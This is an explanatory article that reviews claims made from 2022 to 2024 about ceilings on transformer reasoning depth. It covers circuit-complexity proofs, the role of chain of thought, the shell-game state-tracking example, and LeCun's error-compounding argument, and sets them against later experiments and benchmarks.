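# Predicted Ceilings on Language Model Reasoning Depth and How They Fared

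## What was predicted, and four different meanings of "limit"

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks, nearly all of which use a 2017 design called the transformer. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups argued that transformers would fail once a problem needed more than a modest number of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before. Some groups had proofs, others had training experiments or benchmark scores, and one argument was a short probability calculation. People cited all of this as evidence of "limits", but they used the word to mean several different things, which is a large part of why the predictions are hard to score.

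### From question to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the network turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's list using information from the tokens before it. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Each pass produces one token, and the next pass starts from the longer text.

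Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper, because information within a pass can move up only one layer at a time. The model can perform more steps in sequence only by writing a token and reading it back. A four-layer network that writes a hundred tokens goes through its four layers a hundred times, and each pass can build on the tokens written before it.

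A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. In 2022, users got one by asking for it or by showing the model a few worked examples. A reasoning model writes one without being asked because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The first reasoning model that many people used was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The main claims examined here were made before then.

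### Reasoning depth

"Many steps" needs a definition, and Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, supplied the one that most later work uses. Take an algorithm, run it on an input, and draw a point for every value that comes up along the way, with arrows from the values that went into it. The drawing is a computation graph. Their example is 7 × 49 by the schoolbook method, which looks roughly like this:

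| Steps from the input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits of the question |
| 1 | 63 and 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6 | the last digit of 63, and the carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 plus the carry |
| 4 | 343 | 34 followed by the 3 |

The reasoning depth is the length of the longest path through the graph, which is four here. The two small multiplications don't depend on each other, so a machine could do both at once. The carry depends on the 63, and the addition depends on the carry. Longer numbers create longer chains of carries, so the graph gets deeper as well as bigger.

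Depth in this sense belongs to the algorithm, and a different algorithm for the same problem may be much shallower. For example, He and colleagues list multiplication among the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can compute, given enough components working in parallel. A deep graph therefore doesn't prove that a problem needs deep computation, because a proof would have to rule out every shallower algorithm.

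### The claims

Dziri and colleagues claimed that transformers solve multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a small optimisation problem by matching fragments of computations from their training data, and so break down on computation graphs larger or deeper than those in that data. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), which continued work from 2022, found that GPT-4's plans ran and reached their goal about 12% of the time. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued more generally that language models cannot plan, or check plans, by themselves.

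Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose two functions (find John's mother, then her profession) when the list of people is long relative to the size of the layer. Press and colleagues had reported in 2022 that models often know two facts but still fail a question that joins them, which they named the compositionality gap. Larger models did not close this gap (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026). Yann LeCun (2024), in a Harvard lecture titled *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Dziri and colleagues proved results similar in form for repeated reasoning steps.

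### One game, four limits

The shell game helps distinguish these claims. *MET-Bench* (2025) uses it to test hidden-state tracking. A ball goes under a cup, someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the player says where the ball is at the end. Suppose there are five cups and the model gets the list of n swaps as text. Each position of the ball depends on the previous position and the current swap, so tracking the ball has depth n.

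The number five matters because the possible rearrangements of three or four cups form what algebra calls a solvable group, a structure that allows a shortcut through the list that a circuit of fixed depth can use. Nobody knows such a shortcut for five cups, and most theorists conjecture that none exists. If they are right, the five-cup game lies outside the complexity class TC0, which contains everything a single forward pass can compute.

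**Answering at once.** If the model names the cup and writes nothing else, it has to process all n swaps in a fixed number of layers. A *forward-pass limit* is a bound on how many swaps it can track this way. He and colleagues measured one, using rearrangements of five objects instead of single swaps. They trained small transformers without a chain of thought, giving them the correct running result at every position. The two-layer network kept track of about 8 rearrangements, the four-layer network about 30, and the eight-layer network about 110.

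Only a network of fixed size that keeps answering correctly, with no written steps, as n grows past any bound would refute a limit of this kind. A reasoning model that gets the answer after two pages of notes doesn't test the limit, and neither does a deeper network that handles larger n, since the bound rises with the number of layers. Short lists don't test it either. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people in a line swapping places up to ten times and then asked who stood to the left or right of whom. GPT-4o scored 100% at ten swaps without being told to reason in steps, but ten swaps among three people is well within what a deep network could manage.

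A model can also fail before it runs out of layers. In that test, Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, fell to 54% after two swaps, close to a coin toss. With five cups, a score above one in five doesn't prove that a model is tracking the ball, because when only neighbouring cups change places, the ball tends to stay near its starting point for a while. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore compares its five-cup results with a guess based only on the starting cup and the number of swaps.

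**Answering with a running record.** A model can instead write down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to look up the last entry and the next swap, and write the new position. An *in-principle limit* is a bound that holds for every setting of the weights. The cup game has no such limit for a model that may keep a full record, because the same weights can do this job at step 5 and at step 500. The small transformers of He and colleagues reached 100% accuracy this way at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the experimenters replaced the finished record with filler, accuracy dropped to about 1 in 60, the rate expected from guessing among the 60 possible outcomes.

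The four terms overlap because in-principle limits always depend on conditions, such as a fixed number of layers or a ban on writing. "Forward-pass" and "token-budget" name the resource that runs out, while "in-principle" and "training" indicate whether better weights would help. For example, a bound on five cups in one pass is a forward-pass limit and, if the conjecture holds, also an in-principle limit.

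A single network that does the task under the stated conditions refutes an in-principle limit, whether it was built by hand or trained. Failing models can't establish such a limit, however many there are. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, the rearrangement problem in words, described as rotating an object. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Those scores are poor, but the small networks had already shown that suitable weights exist.

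A model sometimes gives a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to depth, even when it tracks every step consistently. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) prints a transcript in which Gemini 3 Pro watches a video of the game and follows the ball through five swaps. It makes no bookkeeping errors, but its answer is wrong because it misread the swaps on the screen.

**Answering with too few tokens.** A *token-budget limit* applies when the model may write a record, but only one capped well short of n entries. Each pass then has to cover several swaps, and if the cap stays fixed while n grows, the task eventually turns back into answering at once. Given the conjecture above, He and colleagues proved that on the five-object problem the chain of thought must grow with the input for the model to do better than guessing. Peng and colleagues proved a related theorem, which gives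 a minimum number of written steps for a one-layer transformer that applies a function repeatedly.

A model would refute such a limit by continuing to succeed below the stated minimum as n grows, but not by succeeding after someone raises the cap. Failure under a cap depends on both the model and the cap. In the rotation test, for example, Qwen3 models got no benefit from their chain of thought until they had at least 512 tokens for it.

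He and colleagues also trained small networks to write only every second, or every k-th, intermediate result, and every record shorter than n entries left accuracy at chance. The theorem doesn't require a record that long, since one half as long still grows with n. The same paper's four-layer networks could track about 30 rearrangements in a single pass, so they should have been able to combine two per pass. The result therefore looks more like a failure of training than a minimum set by the architecture.

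**Answering after training on short games.** Finally, a model trained only on short games may fail on a long one even when it can write as much as it likes. This is a *training limit*: suitable weights may well exist, but this training did not find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found this limit in transformers trained from scratch on permutation tracking and other tasks, where the written procedure did not carry over to longer inputs. Part of the difficulty is keeping track of the current place in the list. Five cups allow only ten different swaps, so the same swap recurs many times in a long list, with little to show which occurrence comes next. Results improved when each place had its own marker token and the model wrote down changes in value instead of the values themselves.

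Alongside their experiment, Kraus and colleagues prove that, for problems outside TC0, an idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position will not reliably extend its written reasoning to much longer inputs. So a proven limit can be a training limit rather than an in-principle one.

To refute a training limit, someone would have to train a model with the same method on the same short games and find that it handles long ones. If a different format or training method succeeds, that refutes any suggestion that the architecture caused the failure, but the claim about the old method still holds.

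### How the limits ran together

Some of the original claims mix these kinds of limit. Dziri and colleagues state that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, which points to a training limit, yet they also write of "fundamental limits". Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system taking constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning, which is a forward-pass argument. In a footnote, they set chain of thought aside as a change to the original prompt or training, but the planning tests they cite include chain-of-thought prompts. On his slide, LeCun calls the decay of (1 − e)^n unfixable without a major redesign, which suggests an in-principle limit, although e is a property of a particular trained model. He refers the audience to Dziri and colleagues on the same slide, and adds on a later one that these models perform a constant number of computational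 steps between input and output. His NYU seminar slides, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, include the condition that errors are independent, but the Harvard version omits it.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the composition result from one layer to several and presented it as a theoretical justification for what Dziri and colleagues had observed. The theorem can explain only part of those observations, because it applies to answers given without written steps. Dziri's team had also trained GPT-3 to write out its working, and its performance still collapsed on larger problems.

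The account that reached most general readers was probably Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025), whose subtitle included the phrase "a hard limit to their abilities". It opens with the multiplication and puzzle experiments, in which GPT-3 did well on sizes it had trained on and badly on others. Under the heading "Hard Limits", it then covers the proofs about one layer and about many, and concludes that "some compositional problems will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs." This is a fair summary for answers given in a single pass. But the article omits two results from the many-layer paper, that one additional layer makes its hard task easy and that a transformer with only one layer can solve the task by writing out the steps.

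The article discusses chain of thought further down. Haotian Ye, who had worked on a proof of its benefits, explains that it breaks a large problem into a sequence of smaller ones. Ye also cautions that what a model could compute in theory is a separate matter from what training gets it to do, which is the distinction between in-principle and training limits. The article then describes chain of thought as a way to do "more sophisticated pattern matching" within mathematical boundaries. It also groups o1 with GPT-4 as models trained on most of the internet.

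Popular coverage repeated the stronger reading. Mind Matters, a site that covers artificial intelligence, reproduced the passage saying that one can always find compositional tasks beyond a given system. Live Science later reported on a study whose researchers called reasoning failures a "fundamental weakness", and quoted Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who called the models' reasoning next-token prediction "dressed up as a chain of thought". The running record in the cup game also consists of predicted tokens, but He and colleagues' small networks were right every time with it and about one time in sixty without it.

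## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

The claim that no single forward pass can track the five-cup game indefinitely rests on a comparison between transformers and logic circuits. Many of the impossibility proofs from 2022 to 2024 start from that comparison, and so do the proofs that written steps help.

### One forward pass as a circuit

A Boolean circuit turns input bits into an output bit by passing them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes it easy for a circuit to count. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so the running time depends on the circuit's depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

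TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

At each position in a transformer layer, an attention head scores the available positions for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the numbers stored at those positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. All of these operations have constant-depth circuits, although averaging n numbers requires majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and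 then connects the layers in order. An 80-layer network becomes a circuit about 80 times as deep as a single layer's. A longer prompt adds gates in parallel but does not make the circuit deeper.

### What the TC0 theorem assumes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the input length n grows without limit, and that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, enough to write down a position in the prompt.

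The theorem rules out a task only if the task lies outside TC0, which is still a conjecture for the five-cup game. TC0 sits inside P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in time bounded by a power of n, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two classes are equal as still open in August 2026. Each impossibility result therefore depends on an unproven assumption. One pass cannot solve systems of linear equations in general unless TC0 equals P. The result for the five-cup game needs the stronger assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class for circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than both P and NC1.

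The answer also depends on how the model rounds numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that with a constant number of bits per number, one pass can compute only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. They also proved that transformers with log n bits per number can compute everything in TC0 if the network may get wider as the input grows. TC0 includes finding the median of a list and multiplying long numbers, so a task that looks laborious to a person can still fit into one pass.

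Merrill and Sabharwal noted that transformers might solve the excluded problems easily when n is small. They also noted that a model that reads back its own output falls outside their setup, so the theorem never covered chain of thought. They suggested more broadly that the limit comes from parallelism itself. Transformers train efficiently on huge datasets because they process all positions at once, and any other equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

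### Composing two functions

Peng and colleagues instead counted bits of communication. Their result needs no unproved conjecture, but it applies only to one-layer transformers. The prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n people, and ends with the question "What is the profession of John's mother?" The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the table of professions, Grace has the table of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

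1. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Her messages are free, so this part costs nothing.
2. Xavier now needs Helen's profession. Faye may know that the question concerns John, but she has no way of knowing that it comes down to Helen, so her message has to work for every possible mother.
3. If there are n possible professions, there are n^n possible tables, and it takes n log n bits to tell them all apart (with logarithms to base 2). If Faye sends fewer, two different tables must produce the same message. They differ for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.
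4. A transformer layer would give the three a way to cheat. The output of an attention head at the word "John" is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from Faye's words, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. Faye only has to send her parts. For H heads, each producing d numbers of p bits, that comes to H(d + 1)p bits.
5. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, a layer that always answered correctly would let Faye do what step 3 rules out. So no such layer exists.

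Peng and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error rate. If Faye's message is R bits too short, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log n) on random tables. This bound never exceeds one third, so the layer could still usually be right.

The proof works because Helen's name reaches John's position only when the layer finishes, which is too late for the same layer to look up Helen. A second layer could look her up. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the argument fails for multiple layers, so they relied there on a conjecture about memory. A transformer with any fixed number of layers can run in memory proportional to log n. Most theorists believe this is too little memory for certain problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. If they are right, transformers can't solve those problems in one pass.

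They thought this went "a long way towards explaining" the failures that Dziri and colleagues had measured, since multiplication is an example of a circuit. This is the weakest step in the paper, because a hard general problem can have easy special cases, and multiplication is in TC0.

### Several layers without a conjecture

Chen and colleagues extended the communication argument to any fixed number of layers, L, using a chain of L functions. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the last one to be applied comes first, and it has the largest table. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so no information about the intermediate results, which come from later in the prompt, reaches the big tables at the start.

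Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between the parts of the prompt. After every round, they find a large set of possible tables that would all have led to the same messages so far. If the layers are narrow enough, meaning that Hdp is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), the set is still large after L rounds and contains tables that require different answers.

The bound depends on the reading order. In a transformer whose positions can draw on the whole prompt, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough, because the network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Proving a comparable bound for that kind of transformer would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

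### What written steps add

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved both positive and impossibility results for transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and dynamic programming. They showed that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve without one.

Li and colleagues generalized this by showing that a transformer of constant depth that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep the circuit is. Each written token is the value of one gate. The network's position information specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier values it takes. Attention fetches those values, the feed-forward network combines them, and the result becomes the next token.

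In one experiment, small transformers had to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Training on a chain might help only because it gives the network more labels to learn from, so a control group was trained to predict the same intermediate results but could not use them as input. The transformers with a chain still did far better than the control group. With a chain, a single layer was also enough for repeated squaring modulo a prime.

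How much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on how the chain's length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of the following results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
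| About n | Every finite-state machine, including the five-cup game, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The result in the second row comes from Li and colleagues. It holds because a chain of log n tokens has only polynomially many possible versions, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one that matches what the model would have written. This adds negligible depth.

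For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Because the transformer has nowhere to store the tape, it writes down every move, adds up the moves to find the current position, and looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how each layer normalises its input. It shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubted that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would be practical.

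### How long the chain has to be

A chain that grows in proportion to the input is enough for the cup game. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that several problems cannot be solved with a much shorter chain, at least in a simplified model in which each attention head reads exactly one position.

The proof for parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, first fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them. Everything the network computes at a given position, including each token of the chain of thought, then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines all its tokens and the answer, while most of the input is still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity,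 so the answer can't yet be determined, and the chain must therefore grow in proportion to the input.

The same holds for finding a median and for computing the middle digit of a product. Deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another requires a chain that grows roughly with the number of links. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, Amiri and colleagues also constructed a chain whose length is proportional to N log N, well below the N² of the schoolbook method.

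These bounds apply to a simplified model and don't carry over directly to real transformers, whose attention averages over many positions. Parity is in TC0, and some versions of the transformer can compute it without a chain, but training rarely finds a solution that works on long strings. An earlier analysis by Hahn and Rofin, which Amiri and colleagues build on, attributes this to how precisely the weights must be tuned when every input bit affects the answer. Ordinary transformers' difficulty with parity therefore looks like a limit of training. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other model of the transformer allows much shorter chains that training can still find.

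Their experiments suggest that a transformer doesn't always need to write down every running result. Small transformers could learn parity while writing only about every third one, whereas He and colleagues' networks couldn't skip any on the five-object problem.

### Layers that grow with the input, and loops

The TC0 theorem applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let that number grow slowly, in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. The cup game shows why this helps. Two swaps in a row make one rearrangement, and the transformer can combine many such pairs at the same time. The next block of layers combines pairs into fours, the one after that combines fours into eights, and ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps. A similar doubling method, applied to paths instead of swaps, determines whether two points in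 a graph are connected.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly to gain depth. If the number of repeats grows with log n, the loop can solve the cup game at any length with a single set of weights, while a chain of log n written tokens can't if TC0 is smaller than NC1. The 2025 paper *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* cites a result by Saunshi and colleagues that loops can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, given the same number of iterations.

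A transformer that loops a fixed number of times is still limited to TC0, because running a ten-layer block eight times is the same computation as running an 80-layer network with repeating weights. He and colleagues extend this result to models that feed back a hidden vector instead of a written token, and to diffusion models, which refine a whole draft over a set number of rounds. None of these designs can compute anything outside TC0 unless the number of rounds grows with the input. Even growth in proportion to log n is probably not enough for every problem in P, since most theorists expect some, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, to need more depth.

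### How long an input has to be

All these theorems apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the length required varies enormously. For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the formulas give the following thresholds.

| Result | Where it starts to apply |
|---|---|
| One layer composing two functions (Peng and colleagues) | A little over 14,000 people |
| Error of at least one in six on the same task | About 27,000 people |
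| Two layers composing two functions in sequence (Chen and colleagues) | A prompt of more than 10^1,300 tokens |

The first threshold is an ordinary size for a database, but no commercial language model has just one layer. The bound for several layers covers more realistic designs but applies only at lengths that no computer will ever process. Peng and colleagues point out that lower bounds of this kind often vastly overestimate what the machine can do, so two layers may fail at much shorter lengths, but showing this would require evidence other than the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply at the sizes Dziri and colleagues tested.

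The TC0 theorem gives no threshold. Merrill and Sabharwal instead calculated how much a given number of layers can certainly handle. Their construction for finite-state machines needs 4⌈log n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps of the cups and 80 layers for about 262,000 (the paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding). Having too few layers therefore can't explain why the 80-layer Llama 3 70B failed after two swaps.

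The same paper calculates that a transformer with 32 layers can determine whether points are connected in a network of up to 128 points, and that one with 80 layers can do so for up to 2.1 billion. The second figure is less useful than it looks, because the construction also pads the prompt with n³ blank tokens, where n is the number of points, which is already about two million tokens for 128 points.

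They also trained transformers on rearrangements of five objects, supplying the correct running result at every position, and recorded how far into the sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. That distance grew roughly exponentially with depth. On their fitted line, going from 6 to 24 layers raises it from about 23 positions to about 310, while making a six-layer network eight times as wide adds only about 22 positions. The exact numbers depend on the setup, since the same line gives about 31 positions for eight layers, where He and colleagues reached about 110.

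When models are trained directly on the task, the growth with depth is close to what the theory predicts. General-purpose language models learn from ordinary text, and how many steps they can complete without writing them out is a separate empirical question.

### The ceiling of a task

The theorems so far concern what some transformer could do with the best possible weights. In *Ceiling of a Task*, from September 2026, He and colleagues asked what a trained model can do without its chain. They define a task as a question with a distribution of inputs, and its ceiling as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach. If the ceiling is 100%, the task doesn't require a chain. For products in the group A5, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is essentially the guessing rate of 1 in 60, again assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

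They prove three theorems, which hold however the model was trained:

- **Necessity.** If someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.
- **Depth.** If a model scores above the ceiling, no constant-depth computation can produce chains like its own, even approximately. On such tasks nobody can train the reasoning down to a few tokens without losing accuracy.
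- **Locality.** The model gives its answer in one pass after the chain ends, so a constant-depth circuit could also read the answer from the question and the finished chain. All the work that has to happen in sequence is in the chain.

If the chain is necessary, the small A5 networks should fall to chance when filler replaces it, and they did. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the networks still fell to chance, scoring 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

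He and colleagues then ran the erasure test on open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, erasing the chain cut accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 69 and 82 points on two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, and the models could still pick out a sentence that stated the answer, wherever it was. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B scored 33% on the 2024 AIME, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases.

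These losses show that the models rely on their chains, but the problems may not require one. The Necessity theorem puts an upper limit on accuracy after erasure, and a model can fall well below that limit for other reasons. In the paper's control experiment, adding numbers modulo 60 has a ceiling of 100%, and small networks trained to answer directly got it right. Networks trained to write a chain fell to chance on the same task when the experimenters erased the chain, because they had never learned to answer without it. Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500 or AIME, and a fixed set of problems may not have one in the paper's sense, which describes what happens as inputs grow.

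## The argument that small errors must accumulate

A transformer can solve very deep problems with a long enough chain of thought if it gets each step right. According to another argument, a model that can do each step will still fail, because a long chain gives it many chances to make an error.

### The formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this case most prominently. He argued that if each token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he acknowledged that treating the errors as independent is "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 position paper by LeCun.

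The same formula works for reasoning steps, and its predictions depend heavily on the error rate:

| Accuracy per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps | Length at which half of all runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.66% | almost 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.67% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 6,931 steps |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above it, and the model can go ten times as far. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to show that a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. An improvement in p from 99% to 99.9% would hardly register on a test of single steps, but it makes this length about ten times greater. They connect this to a finding by the organisation METR that the length of task AI models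 can complete was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, the error rate only has to halve for the length to double.

We can therefore conclude little from exponential decay until someone measures e. LeCun gave no value for it in the interview, and neither he nor Dziri and colleagues proved that it must stay above some minimum. When Fridman suggested that all the true statements in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun disagreed. He said that fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but that almost all possible prompts are unlike anything in training. His claim concerns unfamiliar questions and would apply to short answers as well as long ones.

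### Two propositions about reasoning steps

Dziri and colleagues proved two versions of the argument, the first for steps that don't depend on each other. To multiply a long number by an n-digit number, the schoolbook method works out n smaller products, one per digit, then shifts and adds them. Suppose a model adds perfectly but gets each small product wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. All n products are right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. The total can still be right if the errors cancel by chance, but this also becomes rarer as n grows, so accuracy tends to zero.

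The second proposition is about chains in which each step works on the previous result, as in the cup game. Let s_n be the probability that the result is right after n steps. Each step turns a right result wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result right with probability at most c.

1. The model can be right after n steps because it was right before and did the last step correctly. This has probability (1 − ε)s_(n−1).
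2. It can also have been wrong before and recovered, which has probability at most c(1 − s_(n−1)).
3. Adding the two gives s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)s_(n−1) + c.
4. The right-hand side equals s_(n−1) when s_(n−1) is c/(c + ε). At that level, recoveries balance new errors.
5. Each step multiplies the bound's distance from this level by 1 − ε − c, so the bound approaches c/(c + ε) exponentially fast.

In their main text, Dziri and colleagues write that the probability of error "decreases exponentially" with n. This is a slip, because accuracy decreases and the probability of error rises in their own formula.

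With ε = 0.01 and no recovery, the model is correct about 60% of the time after 50 steps. With the same ε and c = 0.09, the bound is 93.5% after 10 steps, about 90% after 50, and still 90% after 5,000. If the chance of recovery is exactly 0.09 at every step, accuracy equals the bound.

The argument thus depends on how c compares with ε. Dziri and colleagues assumed c was much smaller because they had in mind accidental recovery, where a model working from a wrong value happens to land on the right one. Such accidents help little in the cup game. Once the model has lost the ball, it can find it again only by making another error, and with five cups about one error in four would do that. So c is a quarter of ε and the plateau is one in five, the same as guessing.

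This is a reasonable estimate for a model that never checks its earlier steps. But a model that rereads its work and redoes incorrect steps doesn't depend on luck to recover, and under the same algebra its accuracy levels off at a high value. Dziri and colleagues point out that both propositions apply to any accurate but imperfect way of doing the steps, so they would apply equally to a person working by hand.

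### More than one valid path

The second proposition, as stated, allows only one correct value at each step. An appendix relaxes this by sorting everything a model might write into valid and invalid states, where ε is the chance of leaving the valid states and c bounds the chance of returning to them. This gives the same plateau, so the algebra still holds when there are multiple correct paths, though what counts as an error changes.

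Most tokens in an answer could be different without affecting whether it is right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry the long-range dependencies in a text, and proposes separate error rates for these key tokens and the rest. In a 1,000-token answer with 50 key tokens, a 1% error rate on only the key tokens would give 60% accuracy, whereas a 1% error rate on every token would give 0.004%. Nobody has fitted this two-rate model to data. It also still predicts exponential decay if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the answer's length.

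The idea of leaving the set of correct answers for good is also a problem, because almost any unfinished text has some continuation in which the model writes that the last line was wrong, redoes it, and reaches the right answer. If "error" means a mistake the model will never repair, c is zero by definition, but e is much smaller than the rate of ordinary slips. Counting every slip as an error makes e easier to measure, but c is then no longer zero.

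### Independence

Independence matters less than LeCun implies in his caveat. The per-step error rate can be defined as the chance of getting a step wrong when all earlier steps are right. The product of the corresponding success rates is then the exact probability of a flawless run, whether or not the errors are independent.

Correlation is a problem when the formula uses an average rate. Suppose a model is 99% accurate per step on half of its problems and 90% accurate on the other half. The average is 94.5%, which would give a 6% success rate at 50 steps. The true rate is about 30%, because the model still solves most of the easier half.

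The multiplication example has a similar flaw. Dziri and colleagues conclude that a model which gets even one of the small products wrong will almost certainly fail once the multiplier is long enough. But each of the n products multiplies the same long number by one of only ten digits. A model that reliably gets those ten products right will get all n right, however many digits the multiplier has.

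Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted the simple formula to measured accuracy. They gave five models three kinds of task with 5 to 50 steps, running each model 40 times at each length, and asked for the state after every step. One task was to rotate and shift a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. Another was to update seven variables, and the third was to track alliances and rivalries among ten people. On the first two, the three strongest models had fitted accuracies of 92% to 99% per step:

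| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% | 98.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 92.4% | 95.5% | 68.4% |

The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were far behind. None of the five was a specialised reasoning model, and most were over a year old when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, so these rates describe models well behind the frontier. On the alliances task, even Claude was right only 35% of the time at five steps and 5% at ten. Each new alliance can change many other relationships, so a step in this task involves much more work than in the others.

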